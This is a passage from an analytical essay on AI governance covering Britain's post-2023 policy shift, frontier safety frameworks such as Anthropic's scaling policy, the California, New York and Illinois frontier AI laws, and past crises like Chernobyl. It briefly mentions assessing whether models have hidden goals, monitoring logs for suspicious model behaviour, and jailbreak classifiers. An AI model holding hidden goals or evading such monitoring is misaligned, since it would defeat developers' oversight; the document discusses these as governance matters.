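| **Who has authority?** | Regulators, the AI Council, industry | AI researchers, security officials, safety organisations and leading developers |

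The last row changed most, and the government's position on new laws hardly changed. This was only a second-order change even though the change of advisers was unusually complete, so authority can evidently move without a paradigm shift following.

The reason was also different from the 1970s, when the Treasury lost authority through its own failures. Ministers now wanted to know what the next models might be able to do, and the AI Council's members were not the obvious people to ask, though nobody had shown that the council was wrong about anything.

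### Better knowledge or the power of developers

Cheung (2025), in *Generative AI, generating crisis*, attributes the change in British policy to a perceived crisis and to a "frame of threat", in which AI endangers humanity as a whole. A frame is a way of presenting an issue that makes some responses seem natural and others irrelevant. If AI is presented as a threat to the species, involving the intelligence services makes sense, and the quality of hiring software seems less urgent. Cheung treats the ability to set the agenda in this way as a form of power in its own right.

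The dates fit this account well. No AI disaster happened between March and November 2023, and existential risk was already in the white paper. Ministers had mostly changed how much weight they gave to what officials already knew. But the perceived crisis may also have been real, since evidence that a frame influenced policy doesn't show whether the frame was accurate.

Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh (2025) argue in *Why and how is the power of Big Tech increasing* that the launch of ChatGPT and the spread of generative AI sped up the concentration of power in the largest technology companies, which used their control of the technology and their political influence to become central to policymaking. They use the multiple streams model and treat the launch and spread as a focusing event. Focusing events often hurt the companies involved, as an oil spill hurts an oil company, but this one helped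 them. Khanal and colleagues add a technology stream to the model's usual problems, policies and politics, because companies that own the technology can influence all three.

A later paper, *The rise of Big Tech as super policy entrepreneurs* (Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh, 2026), calls such companies "super policy entrepreneurs". Unlike ordinary policy entrepreneurs, who have to wait for an opening, these companies have the resources to work on the problem, the solution and the politics at once. The researchers had expected to find more clashes between the companies and governments than they did, according to NUS's *Big tech doesn't just build the tools, it shapes the rules*.

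Other critics make similar arguments. Leslie, Ashurst and colleagues contrast the dramatic language of 2023 with the results, which were mostly voluntary commitments and institutes with few powers. They think the summits passed over harder questions about who controls the technology and who gains from it. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) use a stronger term in the title of *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*. Regulatory capture is when an industry gains control over the people who are supposed to oversee it. Britain's arrangements left some room for this. Sunak was proud that companies had given the government "privileged access" to their models, but a tester who depends on a company's goodwill has a reason not to upset it.

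There is also good evidence for the other side. A government department with one frontier AI researcher could not judge whether developers were exaggerating or playing things down. Hiring people who could test the models was a way to depend less on the companies. Not all the new advice came through the taskforce. The government's science office, GO-Science (2023), drew on more than fifty experts for a paper on future risks. Some of the best-known people giving warnings also had little to gain commercially. Bengio was a university professor, and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field, had left Google that May so that he could speak freely.

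OpenAI's founders set up the company to build human-level AI, and Boine thinks most of its early staff believed in that purpose. She rejects the idea that OpenAI only pretended to pursue it in order to sell products, but she does not conclude that the founders and staff were right. She criticizes lawmakers for relying, in the AI Act, on a sincere belief about computation and risk that other serious researchers disputed.

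Sincere advisers can also mislead. In *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, Leicht (2024) wrote that some politicians left briefings thinking the danger from AI-designed pathogens was more urgent than the evidence justified. When later research suggested that the current risk was limited, the people who had stressed it lost credibility, though they may have been wrong only about the timing. Leicht works on AI policy at a think tank and is sympathetic to safety, so he is conceding a point against his own side, but he gives no figures.

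A stricter test of the power explanation is whether developers got easier treatment than they would have otherwise, which is hard to show in Britain. In November they faced no licences, no new liability and no government veto over releases, but the government had already declined to burden them in March, when the AI Council was still giving advice. Developers probably had more influence over which risks ministers talked about than over whether ministers would legislate. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre noted at the time that Sunak had said companies should not mark their own homework, but seemed content to let them continue.

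### Extreme risks and present harms

Many critics thought talk of extinction was distracting from harms that AI was already causing. Wendy Hall said that since a "March pivot" the government had been looking down a "tunnel" of safety and security risks. She wanted the taskforce to keep its existing focus and an AI council to return to deal with everything else. She thought managing the risks of generative AI mattered less than regulating facial recognition, a mature technology for which Britain still had no specific law.

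Lord Lipsey, a member of the committee, put the opposing case. He argued that people take the possibility of a meteor strike seriously, though it is very unlikely, because it would be so destructive, and he asked why AI should be different. This reasoning multiplies the chance of a disaster by the number of people it would kill. In a world of eight billion people, a one in a thousand chance of extinction gives eight million expected deaths, which is more than almost any present harm, while a one in a million chance gives 8,000. The result depends almost entirely on a probability that nobody knows how to measure. Wendy Hall told Lipsey that AI would not wipe out humanity "in our lifetimes", which implies a probability close to zero, while the signatories of the extinction statement thought it high enough to deserve a global effort. Lionel Tarassenko, an Oxford engineer, doubted that looking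 further ahead could settle the matter, because extrapolation is often "no better than random" (University of Oxford, *Expert Comment*, 2023).

It is easier to investigate whether one concern crowded out the other than which is more important. The evidence is strongest for official time and advisory posts. Jeremy Silver, who ran a government-backed innovation centre, told the same committee that officials he worked with had left other projects to prepare for the summit. The government also set up a board for frontier risks and closed two with broader interests. Leslie and colleagues judged that safety testing "took up much of the oxygen" in the discussions at Bletchley, but they did not measure this.

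There is much less evidence that work on present harms lost funding or that legal protections against them weakened. Public funding for AI research and training continued, and Wendy Hall herself told the committee that "it is not like everything has stopped". The taskforce recruited specialists from the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, to study the social effects of models. Sunak promised that the new institute would look at bias and misinformation as well as the most extreme risks. The countries at Bletchley listed fairness, privacy and bias among issues they considered "critically important". Some of these were statements that committed governments to little, but lawmakers in Brussels kept the strict duties on hiring and policing software when they added rules for general-purpose models.

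Britain's ethics bodies had also begun to decline before ChatGPT. A former senior official told The Record that by the time the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation was working under its fourth prime minister and seventh secretary of state, ministers "weren't invested" in its work. The Centre had designed a standard for public bodies to disclose the algorithms they used, but central government had not adopted it widely, and a board member was disappointed that the March white paper did not promote the standard. Talk of extinction may have finished off these bodies, but they were already weak.

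The argument between experts on biased algorithms and experts on catastrophe also left out harms that neither camp was likely to put first. Boine gives the example of companion chatbots, which simulate friendship or romance. She describes a 14-year-old boy who took his own life after becoming attached to a character on one of these services. The models behind them can be far too small to meet the AI Act's compute threshold, and companionship is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. Cheung (2024), in *Regulating Generative AI Threats and Social Commons in the Public Interest*, raises the broader worry that people will increasingly deal with software instead of each other.

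### Why the methods of 2023 stopped working

By December 2024, Leicht thought safety advocates had attempted more than the policy window opened by ChatGPT allowed. California's safety bill, SB 1047, had failed and left an organised opposition. He considered the safety institutes the main success because they had built up expertise without using much political capital. He singled out Britain as an exception to the general backlash because the new Labour government seemed to be keeping most of Sunak's commitments.

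A few months later, in *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*, Leicht explained what had gone wrong. He argued that advocates had succeeded in 2023 by shaping politicians' first encounters with AI. Ministers knew they did not understand the technology and welcomed famous experts, who passed on their worries while explaining it. Sunak is his main example. Advocates could not repeat this approach. By 2025 politicians knew more about AI, though less than they thought, so they treated an expert who came to brief them as just another person with an opinion.

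The experts had also stopped looking neutral. A politician's aide could learn in one search which side a researcher had taken on SB 1047. In the United States, Republicans associated AI safety with Joe Biden, and Democrats did little to defend it. Voters told pollsters that they supported safety rules but did not list AI among the issues they cared about most. Leicht blames this partly on the movement's initial decision to persuade a few powerful people rather than the public.

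This is one insider's account, mainly of American politics, but it explains why authority that had moved so quickly was easy to lose. The monetarists had a governing party behind them, whereas safety researchers had persuaded a prime minister who lost power within nine months of Bletchley. Neither of the main parties depended on the researchers' ideas for its other goals.

### From Safety to Security

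In February 2025, Britain and the United States refused to sign the declaration of the Paris summit, the third in the series that began at Bletchley. Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) treats this as a sign that Britain had turned away from safety and towards the priorities of the new American government. A few days after the summit, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks, such as the use of AI to develop weapons and carry out cyberattacks, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The American institute also dropped "safety" from its name that year.

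Leicht doubted that new names would help, because people will notice if the head of AI security makes the same requests as last year's head of AI safety. In Britain, though, the agenda did change somewhat, mainly at the expense of critics who wanted more attention to present harms. They had already complained about the old institute, and the new one dropped bias, which Sunak had promised to include, while keeping the subjects safety researchers cared about most. Security officials gained the most, though they had already held three of the seven seats on the taskforce's first board. Supporters of the change could fairly argue, as Improve the News' *UK* summarises their case, that security had always been a key focus.

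The institute kept its technical reputation after it was renamed. In November 2025, Opinio Juris credited it with extensive testing for chemical, biological and cyber risks, and with work on manipulation and AI's effects on society. That range is broader than "security" suggests. The institute had a leading role in the international network of safety institutes, founded in 2024.

Its political standing in 2026 is less secure. In March, Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock* (2026) urged governments to give safety and security institutes formal powers for use in an AI crisis and the money to exercise them, with the conditions for their use agreed in advance. It argued that the institutes should do more than advise and monitor. Most of them do little else now, and when they find something dangerous, somebody else decides what to do about it.

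Britain's institute also grew out of a taskforce inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, set up on Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's initiative without an Act of Parliament. Later in 2026, Andy Burnham abolished that department in his first week as prime minister, as RUSI's *Burnham’s Opportunity to Rethink Information Resilience* reports. Sunak could build a new centre of expertise in a few months because he needed nobody's permission, but this also means his successors can easily move it or change its job.

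## How frontier safety frameworks became routine and then law

In 2023, developers decided for themselves what to do when a test showed that a model was dangerous, and no law required them to write down how they would decide. By the end of 2026, the European Union and three American states required much of this documentation by law. Hall treated institutionalisation as the last stage of a paradigm shift, but a government can also institutionalise a new policy instrument without changing its goals.

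### From threshold to decision

A framework starts with a capability threshold, which describes an ability that would make a model dangerous. The company tests its models for that ability. If a model has crossed the threshold, or the company can't rule it out, the framework calls for safeguards against misuse by customers and against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Someone then has to decide whether to keep training the model, use it inside the company or release it.

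Anthropic has a threshold for models that could significantly help people with an undergraduate science degree make chemical or biological weapons. Evaluators can't test this by letting amateurs try to make them, so they rely on exam questions and simulated tasks. For models that might be over the threshold, separate AI systems called classifiers block dangerous requests and answers.

The threshold that mattered most in 2026 is harder to test. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, has a threshold for AI that automates AI research. The concern is that such a model would speed up the development of its successors, so every other danger would arrive sooner than expected. AI would cross this threshold if a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if Anthropic were to "observe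 or expect" AI progress at twice the rate it would see without much help from AI.

Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two years of progress into one, and because progress compounds, this is a bigger jump than it sounds. In the policy's example, developers normally use three times as much computation each year and get three times as much out of each unit of it, which makes a ninefold gain. Two such years give an 81-fold gain. If *G* is the gain in a year, the acceleration is

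$$a=\frac{\ln G_{\text{observed}}}{\ln G_{\text{baseline}}}$$

and ln 81 / ln 9 = 2. An 18-fold gain, which is twice nine, would give an acceleration of only about 1.3.

A doubling counts only if automation, rather than extra staff or computers, plausibly caused a substantial part of it, and if the trend looks likely to lead to even faster progress. The baseline must also cover at least three generations of models.

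### A threshold crossed by expectation

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covered the models the company had in mid-July and put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. The non-profit METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, saw the unredacted version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low but thought the models might already have crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that, by METR's calculation, Anthropic's private figures implied a factor of 1.97. With the policy's example baseline, that is a 76-fold gain in a year, compared with 81-fold at a factor of two. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold.

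On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on any current model. Waiting for proof would have been risky, because a benchmark can show only how fast research was going some months earlier. But outsiders can check a forecast only if they can see the evidence behind it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because the details could help other developers speed up too. That is a good reason for secrecy, but it means the public has to trust the company on one of the most important judgements in the framework.

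Once the threshold is crossed, Anthropic plans to pursue ambitious security research, log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour by people or models. It also plans to examine its models systematically for bad behaviour and to become better at finding jailbreaks (ways round the safeguards) than all the participants in its bug bounty programmes combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it reached a version of the jailbreak goal, covering biological and chemical weapons, in October, almost three months early.

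A second, much more demanding list sets out what every developer should do at this threshold. Developers should be able to argue convincingly that neither their own chief executives nor attackers backed by the strongest states could steal or misuse a model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic supports these recommendations but says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no shares in the company. The board and the Trust must both approve if the argument for going ahead depends largely on the claim that competitors would create the danger anyway. Crossing the threshold therefore leads to more security, documents and review, but to a halt only in certain circumstances.

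### From White House promises to Seoul

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. They promised to test models for dangerous abilities before release, protect model weights and share information about risks. They did not say what test results would lead them to hold a model back.

Anthropic's first policy filled this gap two months later. The organisation that became METR had been promoting the same idea, so METR is now reviewing a kind of document it helped design. OpenAI followed in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024.

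Later that May, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit, the successor to Bletchley. The signatories included Zhipu AI from China and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates. Each promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in February 2025, and to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below those thresholds. Several signatories missed the deadline and suffered no penalty. Even so, GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* counts eleven companies besides Anthropic that have adopted frameworks of this kind.

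Competition for staff may partly explain why safety frameworks spread. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive writes that he asked new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which of Anthropic's practices had attracted them. After a few such conversations, he says, the companies became much more interested in those practices. Amodei has an obvious interest in believing that his company improves its rivals, but his account fits the timing, since the largest developers wrote frameworks before anyone could fine them for not having one.

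### The California bill that failed

The first serious attempt to turn the frameworks into law was SB 1047, a California bill that state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. It would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety protocol before training, keep the ability to shut the model down completely, hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours.

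It also barred developers from releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable "critical harm", which meant mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from events such as a cyberattack on infrastructure. If a violation led to harm or an imminent threat, the state's attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computation used to train the model, and up to 30 per cent for later violations.

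OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, as did the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and several Democrats in Congress. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk supported it. Anthropic asked for changes, got some of them and concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. The legislature passed the bill in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

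Newsom's reasoning in his veto message was much like that behind the EU's AI Act. He objected that the bill covered models because they were large and expensive, regardless of whether they were used in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. He said it would impose strict standards on even basic functions of large models but leave out small, specialised models that could be just as dangerous, which might give the public "a false sense of security". He did not deny that AI could cause a catastrophe, and he agreed that California should not wait for one before acting.

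Newsom also said he wanted to protect California's lead in AI, and most of the companies affected by the bill are based in the state, so it is hard to tell how much his argument about uses influenced the decision. But he used the assumptions of risk-based regulation to reject a bill built on different ones, which suggests that the older approach still had a lot of influence in Sacramento.

### What the expert report changed

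When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked a group of experts to advise on better rules. Its leaders were Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the state's supreme court; and the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who had publicly opposed the bill. They published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025.

The report takes "trust but verify" as its principle. It compares AI with the tobacco industry, whose companies knew more about the harm their products did than they told the public. The report recommends that developers disclose how they manage risk, that the state protect whistleblowers and collect incident reports, and that outsiders be free to evaluate models. It also warns against relying on computation alone to decide which models to cover. It says very little about liability and bans, the parts of SB 1047 that developers had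 feared most.

Wiener already had a modest bill, SB 53, that protected whistleblowers and planned a public computing cluster. In July 2025 he added the report's main ideas to it. Large developers would have to publish a framework, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state. The bill left out its predecessor's ban on unreasonably risky releases and its requirement that developers be able to shut a model down. The July text still required independent audits starting in 2030, but lawmakers removed that requirement before the final vote. Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after vetoing the earlier bill.

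In Kingdon's terms, the experts trimmed the solution until politicians could accept it. The governor who had vetoed the first version had asked them to do so. The resulting law required developers to describe their precautions truthfully, but it did not require those precautions to be adequate.

### Four sets of rules

The European Union had done something similar slightly earlier. Its AI Act required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks but did not specify how. In July 2025 the Commission published a code of practice, written by independent experts after consulting companies and researchers. The code's safety and security chapter turned that duty into something close to a frontier safety framework. Companies don't have to sign the code, but signing is the simplest way to show that they comply with the Act. Meta refused to sign, and xAI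 signed only the safety and security chapter.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version, like SB 1047, banned developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December only after legislators agreed to remove the ban and bring the act close to SB 53. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | EU code, safety chapter | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
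|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who is covered?** | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with most duties only for those with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Large frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| **What must they write?** | A safety protocol, with a public copy | A framework and a report on each model for the AI Office, with public summaries where needed | A public framework and a public report on each new model | A public framework |
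| **How soon must they report incidents?** | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| **Must outsiders check?** | Yearly audits | Outside evaluation of most new models | No | No |
| **Is there a stopping rule?** | Yes, for unreasonable risk | Yes, but the company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk | No | No |
| **What is the largest fine?** | 10 per cent of the cost of training computation, then 30 per cent | Under the Act, 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

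Illinois restored the audits, one of the provisions that California had dropped. Its governor signed SB 315 in July 2026, and the law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The law takes effect at the start of 2027, and the audits begin a year later. Each of the three states has kept most of what the last one did and changed a few terms, which is how second-order and first-order change usually look.

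Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that federal legislation has largely stalled, though Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027. The White House has so far relied on a voluntary accord. Amodei's proposed federal law would keep the central idea of the state laws, that developers must assess their risks, but would require an assessment every time a company starts training a frontier model or using one internally. The timing matters because models can do damage long before they are sold.

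### What Anthropic strengthened and dropped

Companies can revise the safety frameworks they write for themselves, and Anthropic had revised its own eight times by July 2026. It logs each change, so its policy is the easiest to compare over time, though it may not be the one that changed most.

| Version | Stronger or new | Weaker or dropped |
|---|---|---|
| **October 2024 (2.0)** | A threshold for AI that speeds up AI research | Full testing every six months instead of every three, and an ability to copy itself and survive online no longer triggers stronger safeguards |
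| **March 2025 (2.1)** | A threshold for helping state weapons programmes | The promise to define tests for the next level of danger before reaching it |
| **May 2025 (2.2)** | | Protection of the weights against sophisticated insiders |
| **February 2026 (3.0)** | Regular public reports on risk and a public list of safety goals | The unconditional promise to hold back models without adequate safeguards |
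| **April 2026 (3.2)** | The trust can demand an outside review and must approve the reviewers | |
| **July 2026 (3.4)** | Disclosure of every redaction | Full reports for at least 200 employees, instead of all regular staff, and a narrower definition of automated research |

Some of the weaker terms corrected problems with earlier ones. Anthropic (2026) admitted that in 2024 it had finished one round of tests three days late, and explained that the three-month interval had made its teams rush. Other changes came at a convenient time for the company. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic removed protection against sophisticated insiders from its security standard, eight days before it released the first model to which it applied that standard. It explained that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards, and that the few employees able to steal a model hardly affected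 this danger. This may be correct, but Anthropic should expect people to doubt it, because it dropped the requirement just before it would have had to meet it.

The July 2026 change to the research threshold came a week before the date covered by the August risk report. Anthropic had decided that AI could be speeding up research dramatically without meeting the threshold, if other causes were slowing progress by as much. The change also looks convenient, but four months later Anthropic declared the threshold met, and it counted its own expectations as evidence. It would have had no reason to count them if it had been trying to avoid that result.

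The February rewrite matters far more. The 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model only if it was well below the thresholds or had the required safeguards in place. In the 2026 version, Anthropic promises a delay in two situations. In the first, it is about to build a model past the research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make a strong case for safety, and it will match them. Outside those situations, Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing.

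Anthropic defended this as a response to a collective action problem. If one careful developer stops and the others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one loses its influence and its ability to do safety research at the frontier. The argument is sound within limits, but it was equally sound in 2023, when Anthropic made the original promise. The company also acknowledged that the situation it described had not yet arisen, so it was deciding in advance that it might not put safety first if safety and competition conflicted.

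OpenAI had made a similar change in April 2025, when it reserved the right to adjust its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable ones. Google DeepMind instead expanded its framework that September, adding a threshold for models that could manipulate people on a large scale. GovAI preferred honesty about constraints to promises a company would not keep, and thought the effect of Anthropic's rewrite would depend on how Anthropic implemented it and how competitors reacted. That preference is reasonable if Anthropic's original promise would have failed anyway, which isn't certain.

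Frameworks have also come to rely less on fixed tests. The first version of Anthropic's policy named the tasks a model had to fail. Since 2024 Anthropic has instead required its staff to argue that a model is far enough from a threshold, because specific tests went out of date too quickly. In February 2026 it said that ruling out that a model had reached the threshold for automated research was increasingly difficult and more subjective than it would like. The August risk report contains dozens of pages of argument about whether Claude models might have hidden goals, and includes a review of that argument by Claude.

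### The delayed training run

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model from November to January because the company's security and alignment were not yet good enough. (Alignment means getting a model to pursue the aims its developers intend.) No incident had prompted the delay, and the company would extend it if progress was too slow. Anthropic had also paused general releases of new frontier models until its classifiers improved, and was moving more than 100 people to safety and security work (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*).

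This delay is the best evidence so far that a framework can affect a decision about training. Anthropic had crossed its research threshold three weeks earlier, and the delay gave it time for the kind of security work its plan called for at that point. But the policy probably didn't require the delay. Anthropic committed to delay when it has a clear lead, and Amodei wrote that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. He called the decision proactive and did not present it as an obligation. The decision is also in tension with Anthropic's warning in February that a developer that paused alone could make the world less safe.

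Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimate that the six-week delay will have little effect on when dangerous capabilities arrive. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports their model's median estimate, a postponement of two to three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is so small because Anthropic's researchers will keep working during the delay, with help from their existing models, and can apply what they learn to the later training run.

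Lifland expects more from another measure in the same announcement. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research on its successors. By the forecasting model's estimate, continuing this throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which Lifland's group thinks would delay full automation of AI research by about two months. All these estimates are medians of very wide ranges. The group also favours pausing AI research altogether, so it was unlikely to consider six weeks enough.

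Anthropic said it wanted the time mainly to protect the weights of the next model and improve its alignment, and the estimate doesn't measure either benefit. If those weeks prevent a theft, the delay will have been valuable even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost as soon as they would have without it. But the estimate does show that such a delay gives governments and the rest of the industry very little extra time.

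Some people doubted that it was a delay. A commenter on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, wondered whether Anthropic had just finished one round of pretraining and would have spent the time on later stages anyway. Another replied that if the announcement were false, an employee would probably expose it. Outsiders can't settle this, because Anthropic has not published its original training schedule. Despite the announced delay, Anthropic's shares rose almost 16 per cent that day, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), though a stock that had been trading for less than two weeks can rise for many reasons.

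### Whether the laws make retreat costly

The usual criticism of SB 53 and its successors is that they copy what companies already did. Anthropic more or less agreed when it endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, saying the bill would formalise practices that it and several rivals already followed. A law that requires leading developers to do what they already do will not make their models safer next year. Amodei himself wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026 that transparency laws were not enough.

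Supporters reply that companies can easily abandon a voluntary practice when competition gets harder, and the law removes that option. The law also applies to companies that never wanted to take part. Meta could refuse to sign the European code, but it has to obey a California statute. In 2023, a company that broke its promise would have suffered only some embarrassment. Under SB 53, a large developer breaks the law if it violates its own framework or makes a materially misleading statement about following it.

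The weakness in this reply is that the law fixes very little of what a framework must contain. A developer can change its framework whenever it likes, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise on 24 February 2026, less than eight weeks after SB 53 came into force, and published its reasons the same day, so the law could not have stopped it. Anthropic also deals with SB 53 in a separate compliance document, so breaching its Responsible Scaling Policy would not automatically breach the framework that California enforces. Lawyers will tend to keep ambitious promises in the document that carries no penalties.

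The fines are also small. A $1 million penalty means little to a company that had just raised $81 billion on the stock market. That sale may have done more for transparency than any AI law, since companies that mislead investors can face lawsuits for far more than $1 million. When Anthropic concluded that it had crossed its research threshold, it reported this in a document for investors, and Zinner found no separate announcement in its newsroom or on its policy page.

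Under these laws, the state can now bring a case against a large developer that stops publishing a framework, hides a serious incident or punishes an employee who reports a danger. The developer can still lower its standards, as long as it does so in public.

### A new instrument

Frontier safety frameworks have become part of how government and industry work. Anthropic has an officer to run its safety policy and produces reports every three to six months. California's emergency services office receives incident reports, New York is setting up an office in its financial regulator, and Illinois has created work for auditors. These arrangements would survive the departure of the people who started them, though Britain's growth planning looked just as secure in 1962 and did not last.

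The frameworks also define the problem differently from risk-based regulation, so the case for a third-order change depends on whether the goals changed too. The best evidence comes from cases where preventing a catastrophe conflicted with releasing a model. The first version of Anthropic's policy and the stopping rules in SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act all put safety first without conditions. Anthropic replaced its rule, Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and Hochul got New York's rule removed, but the testing, reporting and publishing survived in each case.

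Europe is the partial exception. A company that signs the code promises not to go ahead with a model whose systemic risks it judges unacceptable, and the Commission can restrict a model on the European market. But each company still chooses its own criteria for unacceptable risk, and the Commission is not yet known to have rejected any.

California's other laws support the same conclusion. Two weeks after signing SB 53, Newsom signed a law on companion chatbots, and the state continued to regulate privacy and deepfakes. California added catastrophic risk to its concerns but did not make it the top priority. The spread of frontier safety frameworks is therefore a second-order change. It would have been a third-order change if the original promise to stop had become law, but hardly any of that promise did.

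## Which crises change policy and which do not

Rules on ships, drugs and reactors have often followed accidents. That is some reason to expect, as many people who work on AI governance do, that governments will put a stopping rule into law only after AI has caused a disaster. But many disasters lead to very little policy change, and some successful agreements followed shocks that killed hardly anyone.

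Seven cases come up repeatedly when people ask what an AI disaster would do.

| Crisis | Harm | Cross-border reach | Clarity of cause | Existing institutions | Ready solutions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Three Mile Island, 1979** | Partial meltdown, negligible radiation | Almost none | Clear: faulty equipment and operator error | US nuclear regulator | Better training and emergency planning | Reform in the US, no treaty |
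| **Ozone hole, 1985** | Higher risk of skin cancer, mostly in the future | Global | Fairly clear after a decade of dispute | UN Environment Programme | Substitute chemicals | Binding treaty in 1987 |
| **Chernobyl, 1986** | Explosion, about 116,000 people evacuated at first | Fallout across much of Europe | Clear once Moscow admitted the accident | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Guidelines on warning and helping other countries | Two binding conventions in five months |
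| **Financial crisis, 2007–08** | More than $2 trillion in lost asset values | All major economies | Fairly clear | Central banks, finance ministries, G20 | Existing bank rules that governments could tighten | Stricter rules and a new oversight board |
| **Fukushima, 2011** | Three meltdowns, more than 160,000 people displaced | Mostly within Japan | Clear: earthquake and tsunami | IAEA and a safety convention | Safety checks, with a dispute over outside inspections | Voluntary plan |
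| **WannaCry, 2017** | About $8 billion in losses, cancelled hospital appointments | 100 countries in a day | Clear flaw, attackers named later | National cyber agencies | A two-month-old software patch | Stronger national responses, little internationally |
| **COVID-19, 2019–22** | At least 7 million deaths | Global | Disputed origin | World Health Organization, with no power to enforce | Vaccines, but no agreed way to share them | Mostly national responses, then a limited treaty |

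The size of the harm explains very little about how policy responds to a crisis. COVID-19 killed at least 7 million people by the official count, and estimates of excess deaths range from 19 to 36 million, but governments took more than three years to negotiate a treaty that nobody can directly enforce. Governments agreed to restrict the chemicals that damage the ozone layer two years after the discovery of the ozone hole, before most people had felt any effect.

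### Chernobyl and Fukushima

Chernobyl and Fukushima make the most useful comparison because they had so much in common. Both rate 7, the maximum, on the international scale for nuclear accidents. After each accident, governments negotiated through the IAEA, an agency linked to the United Nations.

The reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986, and Moscow tried to conceal it. Two days later, workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected high radiation, and Soviet officials admitted the accident only after Sweden pressed them. The IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986) traces the response from 21 May, when the agency's board decided to call a meeting of government experts. Experts from 62 countries met in Vienna from 21 July to 15 August and agreed on two draft conventions by consensus. Member states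 adopted both on 26 September, five months after the explosion. The convention on notification was due to take effect on 27 October, according to the IAEA's *Arrangements for Provisional Implementation of the Conventions* (1986).

The notification convention covers accidents that could spread significant radiation across a border. The country responsible must tell the countries at risk "forthwith" what happened, when and where, and then send them data on the release and the weather. Under the assistance convention, a country can ask for help after an accident. The countries it asks must promptly decide whether they can give it, but they are free to refuse.

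Several things made this unusually quick. The gap in the law was obvious, because the Soviet Union had had no legal duty to warn its neighbours. The negotiators could work from voluntary guidelines that the IAEA had drawn up on both subjects in 1983 and 1984. The Soviet Union was already a member of the IAEA and had just promised its own citizens more openness. The duties also required almost nothing of governments in normal times. Both conventions apply only once an accident has happened (IAEA Bulletin, 1994), so nobody had to alter a reactor.

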